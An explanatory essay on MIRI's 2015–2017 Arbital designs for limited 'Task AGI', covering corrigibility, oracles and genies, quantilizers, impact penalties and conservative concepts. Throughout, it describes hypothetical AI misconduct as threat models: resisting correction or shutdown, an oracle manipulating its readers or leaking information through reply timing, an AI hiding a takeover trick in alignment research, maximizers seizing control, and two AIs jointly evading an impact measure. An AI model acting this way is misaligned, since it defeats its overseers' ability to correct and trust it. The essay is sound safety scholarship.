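# Task AGI, the behaviorist genie and the minimality principle: MIRI's limited-AI designs of 2015–2017 and the question of AI doing alignment research

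## MIRI, Arbital and the idea of asking AI to solve alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to learn and reason across most domains, as people do. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, used a wiki named Arbital to describe a first AGI that would be safer because it did less. It would take orders that have a clear end. It would think about dangerous subjects only as far as an order required, and in one version it would know very little about human minds. These were sketches, and many of the pages list open problems rather than solutions. They bear on a continuing debate about whether human researchers could have an AI work out how to make a powerful AI safe if they cannot do so themselves in time.

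### The institute and the wiki

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its mission at the time was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to build such an AI themselves. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

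By 2015, when Nate Soares took over as executive director, MIRI's staff mostly did mathematics. They held workshops on decision theory and on reasoning under logical uncertainty, and in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and collaborators published a paper on "logical induction". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year and $3.75 million the next. *MIRI's Approach* justified this work by arguing that testing alone cannot show that a search process smarter than its makers will avoid bad solutions nobody foresaw, so the makers need tools to inspect it before they deploy it. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on limited AGI.

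In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that it had focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and that it now works to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligent AI. The Arbital pages come from the earlier period, when MIRI's researchers still wrote about safe AGI as something a careful project might be able to build.

Arbital was a start-up. Its other founder, the programmer Alexei Andreev, recounted its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky pitched him the idea in the summer of 2014 and he declined, but he came back to it in January 2015, lacking better ideas. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. They wanted a better Wikipedia, with one page for each concept and a reading order that the software would adapt to what the reader already knew. They most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site only about that, written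 mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely used, and in 2016 they turned to mathematics. Few people contributed writing. MIRI had a private version from the end of 2015, but Andreev recalled that many months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky slowly began to use it. The project ended in 2017.

That history affects how far the alignment pages can be relied on. They are working notes, largely by Yudkowsky, with colleagues' objections in the comments. The team that runs LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky also founded, had moved Arbital's public pages to its own site with MIRI's help by February 2025. The team's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* credits the alignment pages to Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano "and others". Christiano was a critic as well as a contributor. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team's announcement of the move, estimates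 Yudkowsky's share at about a quarter of a million words. An older mirror on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, also remains in use.

### Alignment, instrumental convergence and corrigibility

The Arbital pages rely on three ideas, and a household example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a homeowner tells an AI to lower the heating bill.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, so that running it is a good idea. An AI told to minimise a heating bill could switch the boiler off in January, which meets the target as written but isn't what the owner wanted. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, compared the task to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once somebody has built it. He disliked the rival name "control problem", which suggests a crew wrestling with a rocket already heading the wrong way. He also thought "AI safety" misleading,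 because engineers have no theory of bridge safety separate from their work of building bridges that stay up.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. A far more capable version of the heating AI would do better with more money, influence over the energy company, and nobody able to unplug it. An AI whose goal was to win at chess or to wipe out malaria could use the same things. An AI can therefore become dangerous without hating anyone, if it has a goal and enough ability to see that resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal.

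Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Suppose the owner finds the pipes frozen and wants to rewrite the instruction. The rewrite would raise next month's bill, which is a bad outcome under the AI's current instruction, so a capable AI has a reason to prevent it. A corrigible AI would let the owner go ahead. The summary in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* calls this "an unnatural property to build into an agent". Instrumental convergence explains why, since almost every goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. The harder version of the problem is to build an AI that reasons as its developer would from outside, regarding itself as incomplete and in need of correction.

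### Oracle, genie and sovereign

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they would serve people. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle only answers questions, while a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a sovereign as an AI that acts autonomously in pursuit of long-term goals in the real world.

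An oracle asked to "cure cancer" replies with text, perhaps the structure of a drug and a plan for testing it. People then decide whether to believe the answer, run the trials and manufacture the drug, and nothing happens unless they act. A genie given the same request does the work itself. It might design the drug, produce it and treat patients, and then it stops. The outcome therefore depends on what the order meant, because killing every cancer patient would also rid the world of cancer. Arbital specifies a cure "without killing patients or causing other side effects", in the hope that describing this one job adequately, though difficult, is easier than describing everything people value.

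If a sovereign's long-term aims for the world include ending cancer, it does so without being asked, when it judges best and alongside whatever else it thinks good. The entry for "Autonomous AGI" in Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes much the same kind of AI, one that would neither require nor accept further direction. Yudkowsky thought it the hardest kind of friendly AI to build, but also the kind with the least moral hazard, because a genie's owners control a powerful AI and face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they keep giving it orders.

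The types are hard to keep separate. According to the reading group's notes, Bostrom remarked that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably also make a generally capable AI. An oracle could also make a genie possible by telling someone how to build it.

On Arbital the genie became the "Task AGI", an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort, and the oracle became a subtype of it. The change came in stages. In LessWrong's revision history, an early version of the page defines a genie as an AI that leaves it mainly to people to work out which short-term steps will lead to good long-term results. Later versions replace that definition with one based on bounded effort. Christiano's first comment under the page quotes the deleted wording, so anyone who reads his objection beside the current text will think he misread it. Other pages changed over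 time too. Yudkowsky created *AI alignment* in March 2015, for example, and was still updating it in January 2017. LessWrong now accepts edits to the imported pages, though its team has promised a higher bar for those in a single author's voice. Readers who want to know whether Yudkowsky held a given view in 2015 therefore need to check the revision history, because the current wording cannot settle it.

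### Why a harmless AI does not help

The Arbital authors rejected the idea of building the safest of these machines and stopping there, because they expected other groups to build dangerous AGIs soon afterwards. In *Minimality principle*, a page he last edited in October 2017, Yudkowsky gave the first AGI the job of preventing the AGIs that follow it "from destroying the world six months later". He did not derive the six-month figure, and the argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that other groups be close behind and that some of them be careless or unlucky.

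Under that assumption, a perfectly safe AI that changes nothing leaves everyone in as much danger as before. LessWrong's *Relevant limited AI*, another of the imported pages, argues that humanity can't rely on an agreement to build only harmless AI, because it lacks the coordination to choose one kind of AI over the indefinite future, and a harmless AI has no obvious use that would stop anyone from building the other kinds. The argument depends heavily on this premise. If governments could halt the development of dangerous AI for long enough, there would be no harm in building a safe but useless machine and taking time over a better one. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the race. In 2015–2017 the Arbital authors looked instead for an AI limited enough to be safe but strong enough to change the situation.

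Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* best shows how hard that combination is to find. It is a dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, and its second half never got beyond a rough sketch. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will be safe only if its makers can give it the stable goal of only answering questions, which is difficult to formalise. He adds that an oracle has to be much safer than a genie, or much easier to build, to make up for being less useful.

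Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth, and then inside three layers of simulation. Bob keeps finding ways this could fail. The machine might manipulate the people who read its answers, learn a lot about its makers from its own code, or pass information through the timing of its replies. Even if it only chooses between two policies for getting the world out of danger, it could choose the one that leads to a hostile AI.

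Alice's final proposal is a machine that may only output proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker reads the proof, outputs a one or a zero, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob concedes that this might work but says the machine is now useless. Alice objects that it could take mathematics beyond what people would achieve in two hundred years. Bob replies that it would advance MIRI's own field by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work there is in thinking of the right theorem, which the machine would not help with.

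### The puzzle

Alice next asks whether the AI could do alignment research by suggesting the theorems. For example, it might show MIRI the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors which keep its goals.

Asking an AI to solve alignment is appealing because alignment is difficult, time may be short, and a capable AI ought to be good at research. The AI would produce arguments, proofs and designs, which people could take their time reading before acting on any of them. An AI that writes papers about alignment therefore seems like a more cautious choice than one that runs laboratories or factories.

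Bob does not think so. Once the machine is outlining a framework for AI and proving things about it, he is "now very worried" that it will slip in a decision-theory trick that lets it take over. By then the machine has a rich channel to its readers, through which it sends them designs for future AIs. His worry is part of a broader concern that an AI able to do useful alignment research may already be dangerous, and that the people who receive its work may be unable to tell whether it is good.

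Earlier in the same conversation, though, Bob speaks well of a very different AI, one that can act in the world and build its own nanotechnology (machinery engineered at the scale of molecules). He says it could protect people from other AIs becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. The dialogue is only half-written, so it is weak evidence of anyone's settled opinion, but the same preference appears elsewhere. Arbital's list of Task AGI subtypes includes the "behaviorist genie", which would model human minds barely or not at all and might still be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

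This ranking will seem backwards to most people. Molecular machinery can do physical harm on a large scale, while a paper on decision theory has no effect until somebody acts on it. The Arbital authors also didn't think the engineering AI would be easy to make safe, and they wrote many pages about its unsolved problems. Why, then, were they more willing to trust an AGI with advanced engineering than with alignment research?

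## Task AGI: an AI that carries out limited orders

The engineering AI in that comparison is a Task AGI. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort.

The words "as fully as possible" rule out some orders that a person might give. An order to make as many paperclips as possible isn't a task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere at any future time and the AI could always do better by working harder. An order to make a thousand paperclips by Friday looks much more like a task, since at some point more work should gain nothing.

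A bounded task can be large. The standing example in Yudkowsky's list of open problems is painting every car on Earth pink. The AI also doesn't have to wait for instructions at every step. One reader commented that the name "task AI" had confused people at first because it suggests an AI without autonomy, whereas they were apparently supposed to imagine "an optionally autonomous satisficing agent" (one that settles for a good enough result). If ordered to paint the cars, a Task AGI might plan the whole job, invent the paint and run the factories. It would not decide for itself that cars ought to be pink, or start painting other things afterwards.

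Yudkowsky contrasted a genie with a Sovereign most concretely in a reply to Christiano on Arbital. In his picture, people give the genie a short-term objective. The genie describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, and the genie then does the job while trying to avoid unnecessary effects. People look at the results and make their next request. His Sovereign runs something like "coherent extrapolated volition", his own earlier proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. It works out what is good in the long term and does it, whereas a genie leaves such long-range forecasting to people.

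### How the definition changed

The page's early definition relied on human judgement about the long term, though the AI might help by describing long-term consequences to its programmers. A later version emphasized that a genie does not need total autonomy and can query its users before acting. The definition in terms of bounded effort came after that, and the name changed from "Genie" to "task-based AGI". By April 2016, when Yudkowsky last updated his list of open problems, he was using "Task AGI" and treating "genie" as Bostrom's word for the same thing.

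An early version of the page included a useful warning that a genie is not the same as a limited AI, because an AI could be a genie solely through its habit of following orders, with no limit on its abilities. The rewrite removed this warning, so readers of the current page could easily suppose that an AI with modest orders, such as painting cars, must have modest powers, when it might be a superintelligence.

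The new definition may also reflect a change in what MIRI hoped to build. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) criticised MIRI's plan, around 2013, to create a world-altering Friendly AI. One commenter recalled MIRI deliberately switching from designing a Sovereign to designing a corrigible AI with minimal science and engineering abilities, around 2016, but was unsure of the date. Others disputed how far MIRI had ever planned to build either AI itself, rather than work out how somebody could.

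### Four possible advantages

A Sovereign neither needs nor accepts direction once it is running, so its makers have to find any misunderstanding beforehand. A Task AGI can ask its user what an order means, before it starts and while it works, but according to Arbital it must first notice the ambiguity.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a system that learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty forests. The tank pictures happen to come from sunny days and the forest pictures from cloudy ones, so "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pixels" all fit the examples. "Bright pixels" is by far the simplest, and a program that simply adopts the simplest rule would not detect any ambiguity to ask about. To ask a useful question, it would have to keep several plausible rules in play and detect that they disagree. Even then, if the AI rates its explanations by how people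 respond to them, it has an incentive to search for whatever wording gets the best response, whether or not people have understood. Arbital lists explaining things without this kind of search as an unsolved problem.

An AI that carries out limited orders could also have limited power. A Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas a Task AGI needs only enough ability for its task. The page calls this possible "in principle", and only if somebody solves the safety problems that come with it. In *Limited AGI*, which he last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky explained why that is hard. Because of instrumental convergence, the incentive to gain ability and resources arises throughout an AI's reasoning, and its makers would have to remove it everywhere. An AGI also has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and about planes, so nobody can build one of them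 weak and the other strong. He dismissed proposals to leave out "drive" or "emotion", which he thought came from a mistaken picture of how such an AI would work. In the standard model, an AI picks whatever action it expects to score best by its goal, and there is no separate drive to remove.

A task also ends, but only if the AI does not keep rating the finished job higher the more effort it adds. Much of the proposed research on Task AGI aims to meet this condition through mild optimization (stopping at a good enough solution) and low impact (changing as little else as possible). Anything the AI has built must stop too. Yudkowsky's car-painting AI might use nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is pink. He also wanted an abort button, and pointed out that it would have to switch off any half-finished nanomachines along with the AI.

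The remaining advantage, which the cancer example illustrates, is that an adequate description of one job may be simpler than an adequate description of everything people value. Arbital assumes that the users can identify jobs that are both valuable and "pivotal", meaning they greatly and lastingly improve humanity's odds. That is a large assumption, because the users must then do the strategic thinking that a Sovereign would have done for them.

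Conveying even a simple goal is difficult. Suppose the users hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell the AI to "do this". As Yudkowsky noted, the AI receives only a grid of pixels, and it might try to get more pink pixels into its camera or to make the programmers show it more pictures. In a comment on his list, Christiano described a small real case he had heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot had positioned a block so that its cameras showed the block sitting in a slot, when the block was actually far away. Christiano thought Finn's team had then fixed the fault by giving the system data on the position of the robot's joints, and he did not claim that the case showed the full difficulty. The case does show that even a very limited goal can go wrong for reasons unrelated to its size. Giving an AI a task instead of a Sovereign's aims shortens the description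 that people must give, but they still have to get the AI to pursue the thing described rather than its own evidence of it.

### How much easier?

Even with these advantages, Arbital says only that aiming for a Task AGI instead of a Sovereign "might step down the problem from 'impossibly difficult' to 'insanely difficult'", while leaving the AI powerful enough to be worth building.

Yudkowsky was not certain even of that. In the discussion with Christiano he gave a probability of more than 50% that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build, and harder to recognise as safe once built. He also gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in two things that both kinds of AI need: getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and reflective stability, which means that the AI's goals and safeguards survive its own changes to itself. In that case, going from a safe genie to a safe Sovereign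 would add perhaps 1% to the difficulty. These are his own judgements, and he offered no calculation for them. An early version of the page gave the worry that the reduction in difficulty "might be merely illusory" as a main argument against genies, alongside moral hazard. The current text lists only moral hazard as a disadvantage, so the doubt is now easier to find in the comments.

The same doubt explains why Yudkowsky told people to think about Sovereigns first, even though he thought Sovereigns might be impossibly hard in practice. He wanted them to list every problem that a Sovereign raises, and only then check whether each one is easier for a Task AGI. He feared that people who started with the Task AGI would dismiss problems before examining them.

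Someone who starts with the car painter may never ask whether an AI's goals would survive its rewriting its own code, because painting cars doesn't seem to involve any rewriting. Someone who starts with a Sovereign has to ask, since it would improve itself as far as possible. When they then turn to the car painter, they can ask what stops it from rewriting itself. If the design contains a good answer, the problem has become easier. But if the only answer is that nobody told it to, the problem remains, because an AI that would paint faster after an upgrade has a reason to upgrade.

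### The people who give the orders

Arbital does acknowledge one drawback, which is that people may misuse the AI. *Moral hazards in AGI development* describes the temptation for those directing a powerful AI to use it in ways the rest of humanity would think bad, such as "declaring themselves God-Emperors". The article calls this temptation a moral hazard, a term that in economics usually means that someone takes more risks because others will bear the losses.

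The makers of a Sovereign face this temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have special power over everyone else, whereas the users of a Task AGI still face it after launch, when they do. For this reason Arbital argues for building a Sovereign eventually, even though its safety problems are so much worse that nobody should build one as the first AGI. A Task AGI is therefore a temporary stage, and the danger from its users grows the longer that stage lasts.

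Appointing overseers is the natural remedy, but overseers can also give in to temptation and may be less trustworthy than the programmers. Arbital suggests requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree before the AI carries out a task, and says this requirement must hold "in practice". If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt within a month to answer to them alone, the programmers' veto would last only about a month. The arrangement also doesn't protect everyone else if the two groups agree to act at their expense.

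Dai's criticism suggests that the Sovereign's advantage here is smaller than it looks. Dai objected that MIRI's earlier plan, if it had worked, would at some point have given a small group world-altering power, and that most of the world would not have trusted such a group if it had known. A commenter replied that this was true of any project likely to succeed, even a large international one, because key staff would probably be able to seize power. Both points apply whether or not the AI takes orders, because the people who launch a Sovereign need to misuse their position only once, when they decide what it will value.

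### Three subtypes

Arbital distinguishes three subtypes of Task AGI, and each restricts something different. An oracle only answers questions, possibly only those from an approved set. Arbital's *Oracle* adds that people often assume an oracle will also be "boxed", or cut off from the outside world, to the point of treating the two ideas as one. The makers of a behaviorist genie limit its knowledge by keeping it from modelling minds in detail, but leave it free to understand the material world. A known-algorithm AI modifies itself only weakly or not at all, so that its makers mostly know its algorithms and its representations, the internal forms in which it stores what it has learned. These definitions allow combinations, such as a behaviorist genie that also does not modify its own code.

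Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes how the last of these might come about. A company runs well-understood algorithms, something like deep learning, on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. The system becomes able to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology through sheer computing power. Staff constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on, and they do not let it improve itself. Many safety problems would be much simpler because the running system would still be the one people had studied.

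An AI that does not improve itself gives up whatever ability it could have gained by doing so. Nobody knew how large that gain would be, or whether a project that gave it up could still reach the decisive level of ability first. Arbital gives this as one reason why MIRI did not confine its research to such designs. Barring the AI from changing its own code would also not be enough to rule out self-improvement. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it. An AI that cannot change its code might likewise build an outside tool that thinks the way it prefers. Its makers would have to watch for this constantly and might still miss some cases, so they would want an AI with little wish to think differently in the first place.

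It is also unclear where self-modification begins. A reader asked about a system that starts with one set of features for interpreting its data and gradually replaces them with better ones it finds itself. Yudkowsky's comments on the same page suggest that the test is whether people still understand what is going on after the algorithm changes. One can describe a neural network in training as "improving itself", he wrote, but training does not change the algorithm that much. This claim was easier to make about the networks of the time. Engineers know how they train a large language model today, but they can interpret only part of what it has learned, so it meets the requirement of known algorithms but falls well short on known representations.

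## How a task is kept from growing without limit

A Task AGI has its advantages over a Sovereign only if it stops when it has finished its task. Giving it a task with a clear end does not ensure that it will stop, even if the task is very small.

Suppose somebody orders an AI to paint one car pink. The result is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But no plan is certain to work. The paint might peel, or someone might drive the car away halfway through. The AI has to compare plans by their expected score, which for a goal worth 1 or 0 is simply the probability of success. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

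| Plan | Expected score | Gain over the plan above |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the car | 0.99 | |
| Paint the car under guard | 0.9999 | 0.0099 |
| Seize control of everything nearby, then paint the car | 0.999999 | 0.000099 |

A maximizer, meaning an AI that always takes the plan with the highest expected score, seizes control. This raises its chance of success by less than one in ten thousand, but any gain is enough because nothing in its goal counts against the seizure. The Arbital page *Mild optimization* also points out that if there is always another plan that takes a little more energy and scores a little higher, the AI has a reason to use all the energy it can reach.

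Giving a task a narrow goal and a deadline does not limit the effort an AI will put into it. Arbital illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the cauldron only has to be 90% full by 1 p.m. Even when it looks full, the broomstick can't be completely sure that it is, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps adding as much water as it can, and the workshop floods.

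An AI is taskish if it wants or tries to do only a bounded amount, in Yudkowsky's words, "at every level of internal organization". One step towards this is to have the AI accept any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success and treat all such plans as equal, so that extra effort no longer counts as an improvement.

However, all three plans for the car meet that threshold. The AI can now simply paint the car, but nothing stops it from seizing control if it thinks of that first. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), MIRI's research agenda on problems of this kind, gives the example of a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

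The limit on optimization has to apply "at every level" because an AI with a pass mark for car painting might still contain a component that improves memory efficiency as far as possible, and that component would have an open-ended use for resources. The AI might also build a maximizer to do the painting, since a maximizer would very probably succeed. Penalizing the AI for its own effort would not rule this out. *Mild optimization* compares such an AI to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AGI because that is easier than doing the work.

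### Choosing from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, made the best-developed proposal for mild optimization, which means stopping at a good enough solution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised her method. She called an AI that uses it a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people would come up with, each weighted by how likely a person is to choose it. The AI ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01), and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original weights. It does better than a typical person but doesn't favor the single most extreme plan.

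The method has a guarantee that takes only two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have a combined probability of *q*, so their probabilities must grow by a factor of 1/*q* to add up to 1 again. Plans outside the top fraction drop to zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

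Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan *a* does and that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

The bound holds even in the worst case, where all the harmful plans are among the top scorers, so nobody has to know which plans are harmful.

Suppose ordinary human plans for getting a car painted lead to a catastrophe one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then causes a catastrophe at most one time in 10,000. This limit is the original risk divided by *q*, so it reaches 1 when *q* is one in a million. At that value or below, the limit guarantees nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

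This is a serious restriction on the feats MIRI had in mind for a Task AGI. People writing plans at random would hardly ever produce a working design for molecular machinery. If one plan in a billion would work, the AI needs a *q* of about one in a billion to pick such a plan reliably, and at that setting the bound gives no protection. The method is most reassuring for tasks that people could nearly do themselves. Taylor and colleagues identified a similar difficulty as the main problem with quantilizers. The trusted distribution must be safe to sample from as a whole, and a random choice from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task.

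The guarantee weakens further over long jobs. If an AI makes three decisions in a row, each with *q* = 0.01, a harmful sequence could become a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the idea to sequences of decisions, modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). It gives an algorithm showing that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, but the algorithm does not supply a trustworthy distribution.

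The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if some plans have large hidden benefits as well. The benefits of some plans can then offset the harms of others, so that the trusted distribution looks fine on average while the top-scoring plans are terrible. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and the safest policy is to imitate the trusted distribution.

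Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. A system trained only to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the designer's real standard. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, was also clearly better at hopping than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at a driving task and at video pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The gain over imitation was therefore unreliable even on small problems with plenty of human examples.

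Quantilizers improve on the pass mark in one respect. An AI that only has to reach a pass mark can do so by handing the job to a maximizer, but a quantilizer will avoid this if the trusted distribution makes it very rare. *Mild optimization* treats this as the key idea in Taylor's proposal. However, the protection depends on what people ordinarily do, and delegation to a powerful AI was easier to call bizarre in 2015 than it is now that programmers routinely start AI agents to do their work.

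The same preference for ordinary plans could also make a quantilizer fail at the job the Arbital authors cared about most. If a good long-term future is very unlikely as things stand, the plans that would bring it about are unlikely too, and the AI will tend not to choose them.

### Charging the AI for side effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper whose first version dates from 2015, wrote the goal of a low-impact AI as

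U = u − μR

Here *u* is the task score, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and μ is the weight of the penalty. The task score has an upper limit but the penalty does not, so success at the task cannot outweigh unlimited disruption. In the car example, seizing control raises the probability of success by 0.009999 compared with just painting the car. The penalty prevents the seizure if μ times the extra impact exceeds that gain. Even a small μ would be enough if *R* correctly measures the seizure as an enormous change.

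If an AI is told to change little, nobody has to list everything it must leave alone. Such a list would be long and would go out of date as the AI gained the ability to affect new things. "Change little" might also be a much simpler idea to convey than "do nothing bad".

Impact is still hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world in which the AI is running with the world in which nobody succeeds in switching it on. To make the failed start a real possibility, they imagined the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then predict millions or billions of unrelated variables in both cases, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the measure of impact, *R*, is the largest difference between the two cases in the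 probability of any combination of these values. They hoped that an AI could not gain much power without affecting some of these variables.

Small actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and so changes who wins. They did not want to count this as high impact, because many other trivial events could have done the same, so they counted only changes that the AI could predict beforehand. Arbital's *Low impact* raises the worry that an AI might then be free to release a poison as long as it did not know whom the poison would hurt. But every action disturbs the whole future to some extent, so if the penalty covered every physical effect, all actions could receive the same maximum penalty, and it would make no difference to the AI's choices.

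A penalty that does affect the AI's choices can lead to other failures, such as freezing the world. An AI trying to keep everything as close as possible to what would have happened without it has an incentive to hold things in place by force. It might set up a weather-control system, edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it, or spread across galaxies to keep them on their expected course. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set their variables to any values. They intended the penalty to catch the AI before it got that far. That would work only if the early steps towards control showed up in the variables, and an AI trying to minimize its penalty has an incentive to look for steps that don't.

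Another failure is undoing the good that the task did. If an AI cures cancer, the resulting fall in the death rate counts as an impact, so the AI could reduce its penalty by killing enough people to restore the old rate. Taylor and colleagues give a milder case in which an AI builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out, because living there would affect the local economy and the operator's career.

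The obvious correction is to exempt the consequences of completing the task. Taylor and colleagues suggested using the AI's model of cause and effect to separate these from other side effects. But this could exempt harmful consequences too. If the AI paints a car with self-copying pink nanomachines, their further spread also follows from the car's being pink. Likewise, if it builds a house badly, the house's collapse follows from its having been built. People can easily distinguish the owner's surprise at the pink car from the spread of nanomachines, but they do it partly by judging that only the spread is harmful. An AI that needs the same judgement has to learn a good deal about human values, and low impact was chosen to avoid that.

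The AGI proposed on Arbital was meant to perform a pivotal act that would reduce the danger from later AIs, and the act's success would change the future enormously. A penalty that counted this change would give the AI a reason to carry out the act in a way that was less likely to work, or to restore the danger afterwards.

Armstrong also noticed that two AIs with the same task can defeat the measure together. If either did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each is counted as changing almost nothing even when their joint impact is very large. Arbital reported that people had "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions, but counted them as progress on a problem that nobody had known how to approach.

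Low impact and mild optimization can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An AI that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will search for any flaw in the impact measure, while one that only gets its impact "pretty low" is less likely to find one. An impact penalty might also keep a mild optimizer from choosing an easy plan with huge side effects. *Mild optimization* recommends combining both with a small, clearly achievable goal, while still trying to make each part safe by itself.

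### Staying close to known examples

Even a modest AI may misunderstand what it is supposed to make. In the "burrito problem" on Arbital, users show an AI five burritos and five other things, then ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule need not exclude poison, because none of the examples was poisoned. The users would have to think of every poison in advance, since an AI shown a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a bad example might learn to avoid that toxin and still use ricin.

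Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the AI should learn a rule that is simple but admits as few things as possible. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also admits −1 and numbers with thousands of digits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much more cautious. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious, but an AI that learned "burrito" this way from five examples could never make a sixth. The rule also has to apply to the burrito itself rather than to its image, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one on camera.

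One reader suggested that this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier tries to avoid them in some sense, and that the hard part is doing so when the examples are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. Another commenter on Arbital felt "hopeless" about getting an AI to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as people intend. The commenter thought the problem would be easier if "burrito" meant whatever a checking process would accept given enough time. An AI able to learn which things are definitely burritos could then earn its reward by making those, without special work on conservatism. But the checking process, rather than the AI, would then have to recognise a poisoned burrito.

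The same caution can apply to methods. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than assemble it with nanomachines. This caution could catch mistakes elsewhere in the design. If a loophole in the impact penalty allowed a plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars, the plan would still include steps such as taking stars apart, which are unlike anything people have approved before.

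Conservatism has the same problem as the quantilizer when the task itself is unusual, since there is no ordinary way to build, for example, molecular machinery that doesn't exist yet. For such cases, Arbital proposes instead that the AI mark the unusual steps in its plan and show them to its user before going ahead.

### When asking becomes steering

Several of these proposals could become workable if the AI consulted the user. An impact measure too crude to control an AI might still be good enough to sort a plan's expected effects by size, so that people can check the large ones. Yudkowsky saw this as a major advantage of a low-impact genie. If it avoided needless effects and reported the large ones, it would not need a reliable theory of what people consider harmful, though it would ask some unnecessary questions.

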